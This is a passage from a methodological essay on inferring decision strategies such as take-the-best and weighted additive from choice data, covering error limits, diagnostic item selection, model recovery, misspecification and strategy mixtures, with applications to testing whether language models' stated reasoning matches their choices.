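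The choice of criterion can matter when the models are similar. *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions* (Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen, 2017) classified 104 people who had each made 160 choices. The strategy set included the usual WADD and a probabilistic version, in which errors are more common when the evidence is closer to balanced. NML assigned 46% of people to the usual version and 32% to the probabilistic one, and Bayes factors reversed those percentages. Heck and colleagues write that NML favoured the probabilistic strategies more, which doesn't fit these percentages. By either criterion, 78% of people were classified as using one of the two versions of WADD, and I trust that total much more than the split.

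### How many errors are too many?

An error rate near .50 means that the strategy predicts the choices about as well as chance. Researchers therefore need an upper limit on the error rate, but they differ on where to put it, according to *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* (2011). The paper describes .50 as the most lenient useful limit but questions whether anyone whose choices look nearly random is systematically carrying out a strategy. In the worked example, TTB's estimated error rate was .333. If TTB had been the only candidate, this person would have counted as a TTB user under a limit of .40 but not under one of .30.

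Errors also make the classification less reliable. Bröder and Schiffer tested their method on simulated choices, and Glöckner reports that it misclassified fewer than 20% of cases at error rates of up to 25%. The exact figures depend heavily on how many item types there are and how many items each type has.

### What a classification supports

Betsch, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Children’s application of decision strategies in a compensatory environment*, used Lee's (2016) Bayesian version of the method and included a guessing model and a saturated model. Preschoolers, nine- and ten-year-olds and adults chose between three houses 80 times in a treasure-hunting game. Three cartoon animals with validities of .71, .71 and .86 predicted what was in each house. The method classified 74% of the adults as WADD users, but none of the preschoolers. It assigned 44% of the preschoolers to the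 guessing model and 41% to the saturated model.

We can't tell from that 41% what those children were doing. They may have used a strategy outside the set or switched between several. Betsch and colleagues added a version of EQW that is sensitive to where the predictions appear on the screen, and it accounted for some of these children. Without the saturated model, the whole 41% would have been labeled with a strategy or as "guessing".

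A label can also depend on one small decision about how to code a strategy. Betsch and colleagues included a lexicographic strategy, which extends TTB to three options, and naive Bayes, which adds up the log odds of the cues. In their table of predictions, the two differ on only one of the six item types, where the lexicographic strategy guesses between two houses. But according to a footnote, a lexicographic decider would go on to another cue and pick the same house as naive Bayes. If so, the two strategies are choice-equivalent on these items, and the children's choices can't separate the 18% of older children classified as naive Bayes users from the 13% classified as lexicographic.

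A classification shows at most that one strategy accounts for the choices better than the others in the set, on the items tested and under the assumed theory of errors. Some strategy will nearly always fit best. Davis-Stober and Brown simulated 25 deciders with random choice probabilities and no underlying strategy, and the method still found a single best model for each.

The posterior probabilities need the same caution. In the worked example, WADD's 90% is its share of the probability divided among five models. If the researcher removes the saturated model, WADD rises to 97%, even though the person's choices haven't changed.

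We also can't infer the person's weights from the label "WADD". A weighted sum whose weights are the cue validities raised to a power makes the same predictions as WADD on the three item types in the example (A, B, A) for any exponent above 0 and up to about 3.9. With an exponent near 0, the cues count almost equally, while at about 3.9 the share trend counts for nearly as much as financial reserves and new projects combined.

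The 30 choices are therefore compatible with a statement like "The share trend mattered most to me", but not with "I always went with the share trend", because on Type 2 the decider chose the other stock eight times out of ten.

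## Choosing items that can separate strategies

In that example, only the ten Type 2 items could separate TTB from WADD. The researcher's choice of items therefore strongly affects what a classification can show.

### How many diagnostic items are enough?

Suppose TTB and WADD predict opposite choices on three items, and a TTB user makes application errors 20% of the time. The researcher names whichever strategy matches more of the three choices. This identifies the wrong strategy if the person makes at least two errors, which has a probability of 3 × .2² × .8 + .2³ = .104. With 20 such items, the probability falls to about .002. The table gives this probability for other cases, with a coin toss to break ties.

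| Diagnostic items | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 3% |

Even a long study can be near the top of this table, because few randomly drawn stock pairs separate TTB from WADD. With 60 random pairs, raw validities as weights and a 20% error rate, choosing the strategy with the most matches gives the wrong one about 9% of the time, so 60 random items do little better than three well-chosen ones. With chance-corrected weights, this method is wrong about 22% of the time.

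Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, discuss a practical example, the priority heuristic, which is a noncompensatory rule for choosing between gambles. In the study that introduced it, the heuristic made the same prediction as cumulative prospect theory, an established model, on 89% of the tasks. When later researchers added tasks on which their predictions differed, the heuristic did much worse.

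### Selecting the items

Jekel and colleagues' method scores every possible item by how far apart the strategies' predictions are. With four yes/no cues, the 120 pairs reduce to 40 item types, because it makes no difference whether a cue that doesn't separate the options is a yes for both or a no for both. The researcher then follows five steps:

1. Work out what each strategy predicts for every item type. Choice predictions are again 1, 0 or .5. If the study also records decision times or confidence, rescale each strategy's predictions for those measures to run from 0 to 1.
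2. For each item type, calculate the distance between every two strategies: square the difference between their predictions on each measure, add the squares and take the square root. With choices alone, the distance is 1 for opposite predictions, .5 if only one strategy guesses, and 0 for identical predictions. Then rescale the distances for each pair of strategies so that they run from 0 to 1 across the item types.
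3. Average each item type's distances over all pairs of strategies.
4. Sort the item types by this average and keep as many as the study needs from the top.
5. Check that every pair of strategies has at least one item type with a large distance (Jekel and colleagues required .75). If a pair has none, replace the lowest-ranked items with others from further down the list, and lower the threshold if nothing reaches it.

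Here are the scores for the three item types from the worked example, using choices only and raw validities for WADD:

| Item type | TTB and WADD | TTB and EQW | WADD and EQW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | .67 |
| 3 | 0 | .5 | 1 | .50 |

The 1 in the bottom row was originally .5, which is the largest possible difference between WADD and EQW, so the rescaling raises it to 1.

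Skipping the last step can ruin the study. Five of the 40 item types share the highest average, .67, but WADD and EQW both pick B on all five. A researcher who kept only those five could not tell a WADD user from an EQW user.

The items that best separate a whole set of strategies may also be poor at separating the two that matter most. Jekel and colleagues list the six item types that their method selected for validities of .80, .70, .60 and .55. TTB and WADD predict opposite choices on only one of them, and WADD predicts a guess on another. On two others, TTB, WADD and EQW all predict the same choice. The method selected those two because it also used decision times and confidence, so a study that reused all six but recorded only choices would waste a third of its trials.

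Researchers can instead find the item that best separates each pair of strategies, but five strategies make 10 pairs and seven make 21, which leaves fewer repetitions of each item. If a language model's stated strategy is TTB and the researcher suspects WADD, I'd choose most of the items to separate those two.

### How much selection helps

Jekel and colleagues tested the method on simulated deciders who used TTB, EQW, chance-corrected WADD, a parallel constraint satisfaction network or random choice. Each decider answered 60 items, ten of each of six types, with error rates of 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. Using choices alone, they identified the right strategy 76.1% of the time with the selected items, 41.6% with randomly drawn items and 18.4% with items from the middle or lower part of the ranking. Guessing among the five strategies would have given 20%, but they counted ties as failures.

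Item choice mattered much more than the error rate. Across all conditions, including those that added decision times and confidence, raising the error rate from 10% to 25% reduced the odds of a correct identification by 18%. Switching from selected to random items reduced them by 71%.

Item selection can't help much if the cue validities leave few diagnostic items. One of the simulated environments had validities of .90, .63, .60 and .57. In that environment, TTB and chance-corrected WADD disagree on only one of the 40 item types, in which the second cue opposes the third and fourth. Six types drawn at random would include that type 15% of the time. The researcher can select it deliberately, or change the validities so that more items separate the strategies.

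### Model recovery

Before comparing a fitted strategy with what someone says about their reasoning, a researcher should check that the study could have identified the strategy. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain how to do this with model recovery. The researcher simulates choices from each candidate strategy, using the study's items and realistic error rates, then fits all the candidates to each simulated data set. A confusion matrix shows how often choices simulated from each strategy are classified as coming from each candidate.

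For ten items of each type in the worked example, an error rate of 20% and only these three candidates, the confusion matrix is:

| Strategy that produced the choices | Fitted: TTB | Fitted: WADD | Fitted: EQW |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTB | 98% | 2% | under 1% |
| WADD | 2% | 83% | 15% |
| EQW | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Each row adds up to about 100%, with correct classifications on the diagonal. The study identifies TTB very well but is noticeably worse at separating WADD from EQW.

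The other cells show how often the method would contradict a true explanation. If a TTB user truthfully says "I stopped at the first indicator that differed", the method classifies them as a WADD user 2% of the time. For an EQW user who truthfully says "I counted the yeses", the rate is 18%. A WADD classification is therefore much weaker evidence of an unfaithful explanation in the second case.

Researchers can also use the matrix to improve the design before collecting data. Replacing the ten Type 1 items with ten more Type 3 items raises the recovery rate for WADD from 83% to 92% and for EQW from 81% to 84%.

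With real choices, the researcher knows only the fitted strategy and must estimate how likely it is to be the true one, by reading down a column and applying Bayes' rule. If the three strategies are equally common, a WADD classification is correct with probability .83 / (.02 + .83 + .18), or about 81%, and a TTB classification is correct 97% of the time.

These two readings of the matrix can differ greatly. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of how people learn which of two slot machines pays more. Their procedure always recovered the random-choice model, but when that model fitted best, the probability that it had produced the data was only 54%, because noisy choices from other models also looked random. The procedure recovered the most complex model only 30% of the time, but when that model fitted best, the probability that it had produced the data was 97%.

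When Wilson and Collins simulated less noisy choices, the models became much easier to tell apart. A recovery test with 5% errors is therefore a poor guide to a study in which people err 25% of the time. Recovery rates are also imprecise when they are estimated from few simulations. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses 25 simulated series per model to check which models of belief updating a 10-trial study can distinguish, so an estimated recovery rate of 80% has a standard error of eight percentage points.

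Recovery tests can also rule out insufficient data as the reason a strategy was not identified. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, asked language models to identify the strategies of two rock-paper-scissors players from 100 to 1,000 rounds of play. The models often failed, but a maximum-likelihood procedure that chose from the same candidates was right every time, so the rounds contained enough information. Wang and colleagues also had models continue the games. In 41.8% of the 282 cases in which a model had the strategy wrong, the overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors were still almost exactly right, so reproducing how often someone picks each option is poor evidence of having found their strategy.

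Some automated systems have a looser standard for recovery. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that propose theories, design experiments and fit the results. They tested it on judgments of which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. The system recovered known theories well from simulated data, but they scored recovery by how closely the winning theory's responses matched the true theory's, not by whether it described the same process. In three separate runs with human participants, the winning theories looked different but made similar predictions. Such theories are fine for forecasting choices, but to test someone's account of how they chose, a researcher would need new items on which the theories disagree.

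### Do unusual items change the strategy?

The items that best separate TTB from WADD are unusual ones in which the most valid cue points one way and several others point the other way. Someone who normally stops at the first useful cue may notice that the rest oppose it and start adding them up. Jekel and colleagues acknowledge that if the selected items put a strategy at a disadvantage, people will use it less, and the study will underestimate how common it is elsewhere.

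One remedy is to hide the diagnostic items among ordinary ones. Jekel and colleagues note that people need only about 5 to 15 minutes for 60 items, so there is time to add many fillers. Another is to use representative items and record decision times and confidence as well as choices. With these measures, random items identified the strategy 89.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for selected items. Jekel and colleagues also point out that rare situations can matter a great deal if mistakes in them have serious consequences.

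Even if fillers stop someone from changing strategy over the session, the person may still treat each conflict as a special case. A WADD fit on the diagnostic items is therefore good evidence of how the person handles conflicting cues, but weaker evidence of how they handle the easy items in between. The researcher should compare the fit with what the person says about the diagnostic items.

A researcher can give a language model each item in a fresh context, so the model can't adapt to a run of strange items. But it can still respond differently to a strange item than to an ordinary one.

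### Choosing items as the answers come in

A researcher can also choose each item in light of the previous answers. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, study a method called adaptive design optimization. It starts with a probability for each model and for each value of the model's parameters. Before every trial, it calculates how much information each possible item should provide, presents the best one, and updates the probabilities after the answer. The expected information about which model *m* is correct is:

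*U* = Σₘ *p*(*m*) Σᵧ *p*(*y* | *m*) log₂ [*p*(*m* | *y*) / *p*(*m*)]

Here *y* is a possible answer to the item. Suppose two strategies are equally probable and the error rate is 20%. An item on which they make opposite predictions then provides .28 bits on average, while identifying the strategy with certainty would take one bit. An item provides .07 bits if one strategy predicts A and the other predicts a guess, and none if both predict A. With raw validities as weights, no item can provide more than .07 bits for separating WADD from EQW.

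The calculation is risky because it relies on the starting probabilities. Sloman and colleagues simulated 100-trial memory experiments to distinguish two models of forgetting. When the assumed distribution of parameter values was right, the adaptive method found the correct model faster than a fixed list of items did. When the distribution was wrong, the evidence initially favoured the wrong model, and the adaptive method made this worse.

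The same thing could happen with the stock problems. Suppose the procedure assumes that WADD users weight cues by their raw validities. It might then present many items in which the share trend favours A and the last two cues favour B, because this version of WADD picks B. But someone using chance-corrected weights picks A, just as TTB does. Each of these items would move the classification further towards TTB, even though the person was adding up all the cues.

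Sloman and colleagues suggest simulating the experiment beforehand with several populations to see whether it still identifies the right model. Another option is to use the early trials to estimate parameters. An earlier study of how people trade off money now against money later used three quarters of its trials for this.

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* reports that optimized designs left less uncertainty than baseline designs about which model best matched each human participant. But lower uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the best-matching model is the true one. Checking that still requires simulated deciders, because nobody knows the true model for real people.

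### What repeated sampling adds

Researchers can easily ask a language model the same question many times. Freedman and Toni fitted their regression using 400 problems per theme. They wrote each problem in four versions and sampled each version three times, for 4,800 responses per model setting. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model picks A on an item. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is 23 percentage points with three samples and 4 with a hundred.

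But if two strategies favor the same answer on an item, extra samples of that item can't separate them unless the strategies predict different error rates, for instance if one predicts A 99% of the time and the other 80%.

A model may make the same mistake every time it is given a particular item, so 20 samples of one diagnostic item usually provide less evidence than one sample each of 20 different items. The 0.2% figure for 20 items assumes independent errors. Freedman and Toni varied the order of the attributes and swapped which option was labeled A, which helps expose mistakes that depend on the layout.

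Their results also show that more consistent answers aren't necessarily more informative about the strategy. They compared the models' direct choices with choices calculated from the models' ratings of how decisive each attribute was. Across different versions and samples of the same problem, pairs of rating-based choices agreed 84% of the time and pairs of direct choices 73%. Yet the most common rating-based choice matched the regression's prediction on 74% of problems, compared with 87% for the most common direct choice.

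## When the fitted model is the wrong model

A model recovery test can't detect every problem, because its simulated deciders always use one of the candidate strategies and make errors of the assumed kind, while a real person or language model may do neither. Misspecification, a mismatch between the fitted model's assumptions and the process that produced the choices, can make a true explanation look false. It can come from a missing strategy, a wrong theory of errors, a cue order that the decider doesn't use, or parameters that can substitute for one another.

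### A strategy that nobody fitted

Suppose someone distrusts the share trend, ignores it, and counts the yeses on the other three indicators. They guess on Type 1 (share trend and reserves against new projects) and pick B on Type 2 (share trend against reserves and new projects) and Type 3 (share trend against established company). None of TTB, WADD and EQW predicts this pattern of choices.

With 30 items of each type and a 10% error rate, the person would choose A about 15, 3 and 3 times. If the researcher compares only TTB, WADD, EQW and guessing, EQW has the lowest BIC, at 119.4 against 124.8 for guessing. Its estimated error rate is 30%, so a limit of .40 would not exclude it. The person then truthfully says "I ignored the share trend", and the researcher records a mismatch with EQW.

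### Relative and absolute fit

That comparison measures relative fit, meaning which candidate strategy fits the choices best. Absolute fit is whether a candidate could plausibly have produced those choices. Moshagen and Hilbig argue in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* that researchers often neglect absolute fit and treat all errors as random when some are systematic. In their view, the best-fitting strategy must also pass a separate test of absolute fit.

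The usual test compares the strategy with the saturated model, which gives each item type its own choice rate:

G² = 2(ln *L* of the saturated model − ln *L* of the strategy)

If the strategy is right and there are enough choices, G² follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of item types minus the number of free parameters. For the person who ignored the share trend, EQW has a G² of 34.3 with two degrees of freedom. The probability that a true EQW user would produce a value that large is less than one in ten million.

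The test also detects uneven errors that a match rate does not show. If someone sees 100 items of each of the three types and chooses A on 80, 70 and 60 of them, TTB matches 70% of the choices but has a G² of 9.7. A TTB user would produce a G² that high less than 1% of the time.

Adding the saturated model to the comparison has a similar effect. In a later study, Moshagen and Hilbig simulated 1,000 people who guessed on Type 1 and favoured B on the other two types. Without the saturated model, their procedure labelled 93% of them EQW users and the rest guessers. When the model was included, the procedure left 99.9% unclassified and still recognised 96.8% of simulated people who used one of the candidate strategies.

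The result of this test depends on the number of choices. With ten items per type, choice rates of 80%, 70% and 60% give a G² of about 1, and TTB passes. With 1,000 items per type, the same rates give a G² of 97, and TTB fails. Researchers can collect thousands of choices from a language model, enough to reject almost any simple strategy, so they should also look at how large the misfit is and where it occurs.

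A failed test of fit doesn't show what is wrong, because uneven errors or a change of strategy partway through can cause the same misfit as a missing strategy. A missing strategy could also explain some trials where what a person says while thinking aloud contradicts the fitted strategy. A model can pass the test even if it lacks a strategy that predicts the same choices as the selected one.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine language models choose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. They fitted several versions of prospect theory, an account of human choice in which the value of money follows a curve and losses can weigh more than gains. A version of this theory fitted best for eight of the nine models, but nothing fitted llama-4-maverick well, which a table listing only the best fit for each model would not show. Llama-4-maverick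 took the gamble on 32% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value, and on 23% when it had the lower.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the language models how good or bad each outcome would feel and built a choice model from those ratings. In one condition, where kimi-k2.5 could see its earlier answers, this feelings-based model beat prospect theory by 408 BIC points. The rival models in that comparison assumed that all 30 simulated participants shared the same parameters. When they fitted prospect theory to each participant separately, the feelings-based model no longer won, so its earlier lead is weak evidence that the stated feelings guided the choices.

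### Errors that depend on the item

The standard method assumes one error rate per strategy. This is doubtful for anyone who adds up evidence, because close calls should produce more errors than easy ones. With chance-corrected weights, WADD favours A by .50 on Type 1 and by .30 on Type 3, but favours B by only .10 on Type 2. Suppose the probability of choosing A follows an S-shaped curve:

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4*d*))

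Here *d* is A's lead in the weighted sum. The person then departs from WADD 12% of the time on Type 1, 23% on Type 3 and 40% on Type 2.

Only Type 2 items separate WADD from TTB. Over ten of them, this person's choices would fit TTB better than WADD 27% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. For someone with the same average error rate spread evenly over all the items, the figure would be only 5%. The items a researcher selects to separate two strategies can therefore be the ones on which a weighted sum is least reliable.

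Moshagen and Hilbig tested the standard method on 1,000 simulated people who followed this curve, with 30 choices per type. The method classified fewer than 30% of them as WADD users, left 67% unclassified, and classified the rest as EQW or TTB users.

Their solution is an order constraint. Instead of one error rate, the probabilistic version of WADD has a separate rate for each type, but the rates must follow the order of difficulty:

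*e*₁ ≤ *e*₃ ≤ *e*₂ ≤ .50

If someone chooses A on 80, 40 and 70 of 100 items of the three types, the estimated error rates are .20, .40 and .30, which satisfy the constraint. If the estimates for Types 2 and 3 were swapped, this version of WADD would not fit well.

BIC can't compare such a model fairly with the saturated model. Both have three free parameters, so BIC penalizes them equally and the constrained model can at best tie. But the constraint allows only one forty-eighth of the possible combinations of error rates, which normalized maximum likelihood and Bayes factors take into account. If all combinations are equally plausible beforehand, a Bayes factor can favour the constrained model by up to 48 to 1.

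Adding order constraints also changed how real people were classified. Moshagen and Hilbig had 79 people make 96 choices each between fictional products, using four expert ratings with validities from .90 to .60. The standard method left more than a third of them unclassified, while the version with order constraints left three. Of the people the new version assigned to probabilistic WADD, the standard method had left 59% unclassified and classified 41% as ordinary WADD users. A researcher using the standard method might have concluded that many of these people followed no known strategy, even though their choices fitted a noisy weighted sum.

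Heck and colleagues applied the same idea to TTB. In their probabilistic TTB, errors become more common as the person has to check more cues before finding one that separates the options. Under normalized maximum likelihood, this version best described 2% of the 104 participants, compared with 7% for ordinary TTB. That is evidence against this theory of TTB errors, but it rests on about nine people.

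For language models, the treatment of ties may be the weakest part of the error theory. The standard method assumes that a decider picks each option half the time when its strategy finds no difference between them. When Marks and Vollberg gave the gamble and the sure amount the same expected value, most models chose the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that many models' choices depend strongly on which option comes first.

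Suppose a model counts the yeses and picks the first-listed stock when the counts are equal. If Stock A always comes first, the model chooses A, B and A on the three types, exactly as WADD predicts. Its statement "I counted the yeses" would be true, but the fit would contradict it. Swapping the order of the stocks on half the trials would reveal the tie rule, because the model's choices on ties would change with the order.

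### The decider's own order of cues

TTB checks the cues in order of validity, but the person deciding may use a different order. Suppose someone checks financial reserves first and the share trend second, and stops at the first cue that differs between the stocks. The reserves favour A on Type 1 and B on Type 2. On Type 3 the reserves don't differ, so the person chooses A based on the share trend. These choices again match WADD's predictions. The person looks like a perfect WADD user without ever adding up the cues, because the researcher's TTB model has the top two cues in the opposite order from the one the person uses.

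This could be common with the four item types that Heck and colleagues used. Four cues can be put in 24 orders. Suppose a person goes through the cues in one of these orders, decides on the first cue that differs between the options, and makes no errors. Under eight of the orders, this person would make the choices that standard TTB predicts, and under four, the choices that WADD predicts. Under the other twelve, the choices match neither strategy, and EQW fits better than both. If all orders were equally common and the strategy set contained only these three, two thirds of these people would receive a compensatory label.

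The saturated model would catch the twelve orders that fit nothing well. It can't catch the four that match WADD exactly.

A better check is to measure the decider's ranking of the cues first. For each of the six pairs of cues, the researcher presents items on which one cue favours A and the other favours B. Consistent answers reveal the ranking, whether it comes from a search order or from weights. The researcher then presents items on which the top-ranked cue opposes several others, to distinguish a decider who stops at the first cue that favours an option from one who adds up the cues.

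The researcher can also take candidate strategies from the decider's stated reasoning. If a model writes "I looked at the reserves first", the researcher can add a TTB that checks reserves first to the strategy set and test it on new choices. They can also add all 24 orders, but a strategy that may use any order is more flexible and needs a larger penalty.

### Parameters that stand in for one another

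Sometimes the fitted model has the right form, but its parameters can't be estimated separately. Ge and colleagues asked 20 language models and 360 people to choose between gambles, such as an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. Each pair appeared once as gains and once as losses. The researchers either stated the probabilities or showed a history of past payoffs.

The models fell into two groups. The frontier models trained for reasoning chose much like someone who maximises expected payoff, with correlations of .86 to 1. The conversational models had correlations below .5 and were more sensitive to the order of the options and to being asked for an explanation. Neither group closely resembled people. These findings come directly from the choices, without a fitted model.

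The fitted parameters are much less secure. In the standard version of prospect theory that they used, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^σ and a loss of *x* has the value −λ*x*^σ, where λ is loss aversion. A further parameter, γ, describes how the decider distorts probabilities. The probability of choosing A over B is:

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[*u*(A) − *u*(B)]))

Here *u* is the total value of an option and β is choice sensitivity, which sets how reliably the decider picks the better option. If every outcome is a loss or zero, λ multiplies both totals, so the formula depends only on the product βλ. A decider with a λ of 2 and a β of 3 makes the same choices as one with a λ of 3 and a β of 2, so you can't tell from choices between losses alone whether someone dislikes losses strongly or just chooses consistently.

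Ge and colleagues therefore preferred a version with no λ and separate sensitivities for gains and losses. None of their gambles mixes gains with losses, so this is the standard version rewritten, with β as the sensitivity to gains and βλ as the sensitivity to losses. The estimates still came out very differently:

| Decider and version | σ | γ | Sensitivity to gains | Sensitivity to losses | Mean squared error |
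|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard | .04 | .13 | .49 | 32 | .004 |
| People, separate sensitivities | .87 | .79 | 96 | .01 | .004 |
| GPT-5.1, standard | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | .002 |
| GPT-5.1, separate sensitivities | .87 | .81 | 1,000 | 802 | .001 |

The standard version of the model implies that people are 66 times as sensitive to losses as to gains, while the other version implies that they choose between losses almost at random. For GPT-5.1, two nearly perfect fits imply opposite attitudes to risk, because one has a σ above 1, which means risk seeking, and the other has a σ below 1, which means risk aversion.

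Part of the difference comes from limiting all parameters to between .01 and 1,000, because the standard version would need a λ of about .0001 to reproduce the second row. But the main difficulty is that the directly described gambles provide only six different problems for estimating four parameters. The 95% interval for people's σ runs from .32 to 3.59. For GPT-5.1, the interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the σ estimate of .87. This suggests that the fitting procedure jumped between solutions that were about equally good.

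If GPT-5.1 described itself as slightly risk-averse, one row of the table would support that description and another would contradict it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the parameters as a summary of behaviour rather than a mechanism. Gambles that mix gains and losses would help, because λ then changes the balance between them within a single option. A parameter recovery test can also reveal this fault, but not the other three.

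### Fitted parameters as a projection

Researchers can also accept that the model is wrong and make weaker claims about its parameters. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits a model from research on people to choices in bandit tasks, in which a decider repeatedly picks one of several options and learns an option's payoff only by trying it. The model has one parameter for sensitivity to estimated payoffs, one for a bonus on options the decider knows little about, and one for a tendency to repeat the last choice.

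Zhang and colleagues describe the fit as a projection, which finds the settings of the human model that come closest to the observed choices. They don't assume that language models work the way the human model does. To see whether the settings mean anything for other kinds of decision-maker, they fitted the model to three algorithms whose workings they knew.

Some of the results were reassuring. The estimated uncertainty bonus was large for the upper confidence bound algorithm, which does add such a bonus. Another algorithm picks at random on a fixed share of trials, and its estimated payoff sensitivity fell as that share rose.

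Other results show how a projection can mislead. All three algorithms appeared to have a tendency to repeat choices, though none has one built in. They keep picking whatever looks best until new payoffs change the estimates. When the researchers increased the uncertainty bonus in the upper confidence bound algorithm, its estimated payoff sensitivity fell. In the human model, lower sensitivity means more random choice, but the algorithm always takes the option with the highest score.

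A projection is therefore useful for comparing deciders on one scale. For instance, Zhang and colleagues found that enabling thinking generally raised the models' uncertainty bonus in a two-option task. But a projection is poor evidence against a particular explanation. If a model writes "I don't prefer to repeat my last choice", a positive repetition parameter doesn't show that the statement is false.

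### A bluffing habit that looks like strategy

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined their earlier claims about how seven language models play games. In the first release of the paper, they had sorted the models into strategic types, such as near-equilibrium and near-random players. In one game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. A player gains points for challenging a bluff and loses points for challenging an honest claim.

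The audit compared the game-theoretic models with a much simpler alternative, a single bluff rate for each language model. It fitted each of these to 70% of the games and used it to predict decisions in the rest, including only rounds in which the private number was 3 or lower. For all five language models with reliable data, the single rate predicted at least as well as every game-theoretic model. GPT-4o-mini, for example, bluffed on 11% of these rounds. Its constant rate gave each new decision a typical probability of .70, while a standard model of imperfectly rational play gave .50, which is chance level.

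Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a habit can be mistaken for a strategy. It bluffed on 73% of the rounds where its private number was 3 or lower, close to the equilibrium's rate of two thirds. A constant rate of two thirds predicted its decisions as well as its own fitted rate did. But the equilibrium requires a player to always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3. Claude Haiku did nearly the reverse, bluffing 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3.

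The habit may not be a stable property of the model. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the game to remove the story and the word "bluff", GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% to over 65% in games against itself, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

One apparent type came from the software. A limit on response length cut off Kimi K2 before it answered, and the program recorded a default move instead. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players choose to cooperate or defect, 78% of its responses were empty, and the program counted each as a defection. The first release described the resulting pattern as strategic timing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew that claim and now check every recorded move against the raw response.

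The audit doesn't show that the models reason without strategy. The rationality parameter was calculated with payoffs from an earlier description of the game, which differed from those the models faced, so a version with the right payoffs might do better. The paper's recovery study recovered the parameter accurately from simulated choices, but it couldn't reveal the error because the simulated players used the same wrong payoffs.

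### When a wrong model predicts well

Every model of a decider simplifies, so a researcher could argue that a model should be judged by how well it predicts new choices. That is the right test for forecasting. Good prediction also gives some protection against fitting noise and can rule out explanations that imply different choices.

Predictive accuracy is much weaker evidence about process. The single bluff rate was often the best predictor in the audit, but it doesn't explain why a model bluffs. New choices also provide little extra evidence if they come from the same kinds of items. WADD would keep predicting the choices of the person who checks reserves first as long as the researcher used only Types 1, 2 and 3. It would fail on an item where A has the reserves and B has the share trend and new projects, because WADD picks B and this person picks A.

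We can test some explanations without choosing a strategy model. If Claude Haiku had written "I bluff more often when my number is very low", the bluff rates for 1, 2 and 3 would contradict it.

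## Mixtures of strategies across trials

A person might follow the share trend on one stock problem and add up the indicators on the next. This use of different strategies by one person on different trials is called a strategy mixture. A researcher who fits a single strategy to a mixture will usually get the most common one and treat the other choices as application errors, which makes the person's honest explanations of those choices look false.

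Occasional errors in applying a single strategy can produce a similar record of choices. So can a lasting switch from one strategy to another partway through the trials.

### Fourteen choices out of twenty

Suppose someone answers 100 stock problems. On 20 of them, the share trend favours A while reserves and new projects favour B (Type 2 in the earlier examples), so TTB predicts A and WADD predicts B. Both strategies predict A on the other 80, which are 40 Type 1 and 40 Type 3 problems. The person chooses A on all 80 and on 14 of the 20 on which the strategies differ.

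TTB matches 94 of the 100 choices. With a constant error rate of .06, its log-likelihood is 94 ln(.94) + 6 ln(.06) = −22.7. WADD matches 86, and with an error rate of .14 its log-likelihood is −40.5.

Now suppose the person chooses a strategy separately on each trial, TTB with probability .7 and WADD with probability .3, and never makes an error. The 80 choices on which the strategies agree then have probability 1 and add nothing to the log-likelihood, which is 14 ln(.7) + 6 ln(.3) = −12.2. The choices are about 36,000 times as probable under this mixture as under TTB with errors. Both models have one free parameter, so BIC penalizes them equally.

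TTB does badly because all six of its errors fall on the 20 diagnostic items. An error rate of 6% should produce about one error on those items and five on the other 80. If six errors were scattered at random over all 100 items, all six would land on the diagnostic ones about once in 31,000 times.

The 80 items can't separate TTB from WADD, but they are needed to show how rarely the person makes errors. With only the 20 diagnostic items, TTB with a 30% error rate would also score −12.2. Whenever two strategies disagree on every item, a mixture of them makes the same predictions as one of them with a constant error rate.

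### Mixtures as a rival to error

Davis-Stober and Brown consider single strategies with errors capped at 3% or 20%, as well as a mixture of strategies with no errors. Their example of a mixture is a diner who orders the cheapest meal on some days and chooses by quality on others.

The predicted choice rate for a mixture is the average of the strategies' predictions, weighted by how often the person uses each one, so mixtures can be tested. In one of their examples, TTB predicts the first option on both of two item types, WADD predicts it only on the second type, and EQW predicts it on neither. Someone who mixes these strategies without error chooses the first option on the first type only when using TTB, but on the second type when using either TTB or WADD. The rate therefore can't be higher on the first type. Rates of 80% on the first type and 40% on the second, measured over enough trials,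 would rule out every error-free mixture of the three.

Mixtures still fit a lot of data. A mixture had the best score for 22 of Davis-Stober and Brown's 25 simulated deciders, none of which used a strategy. A mixture therefore needs a test of absolute fit as much as a single strategy does.

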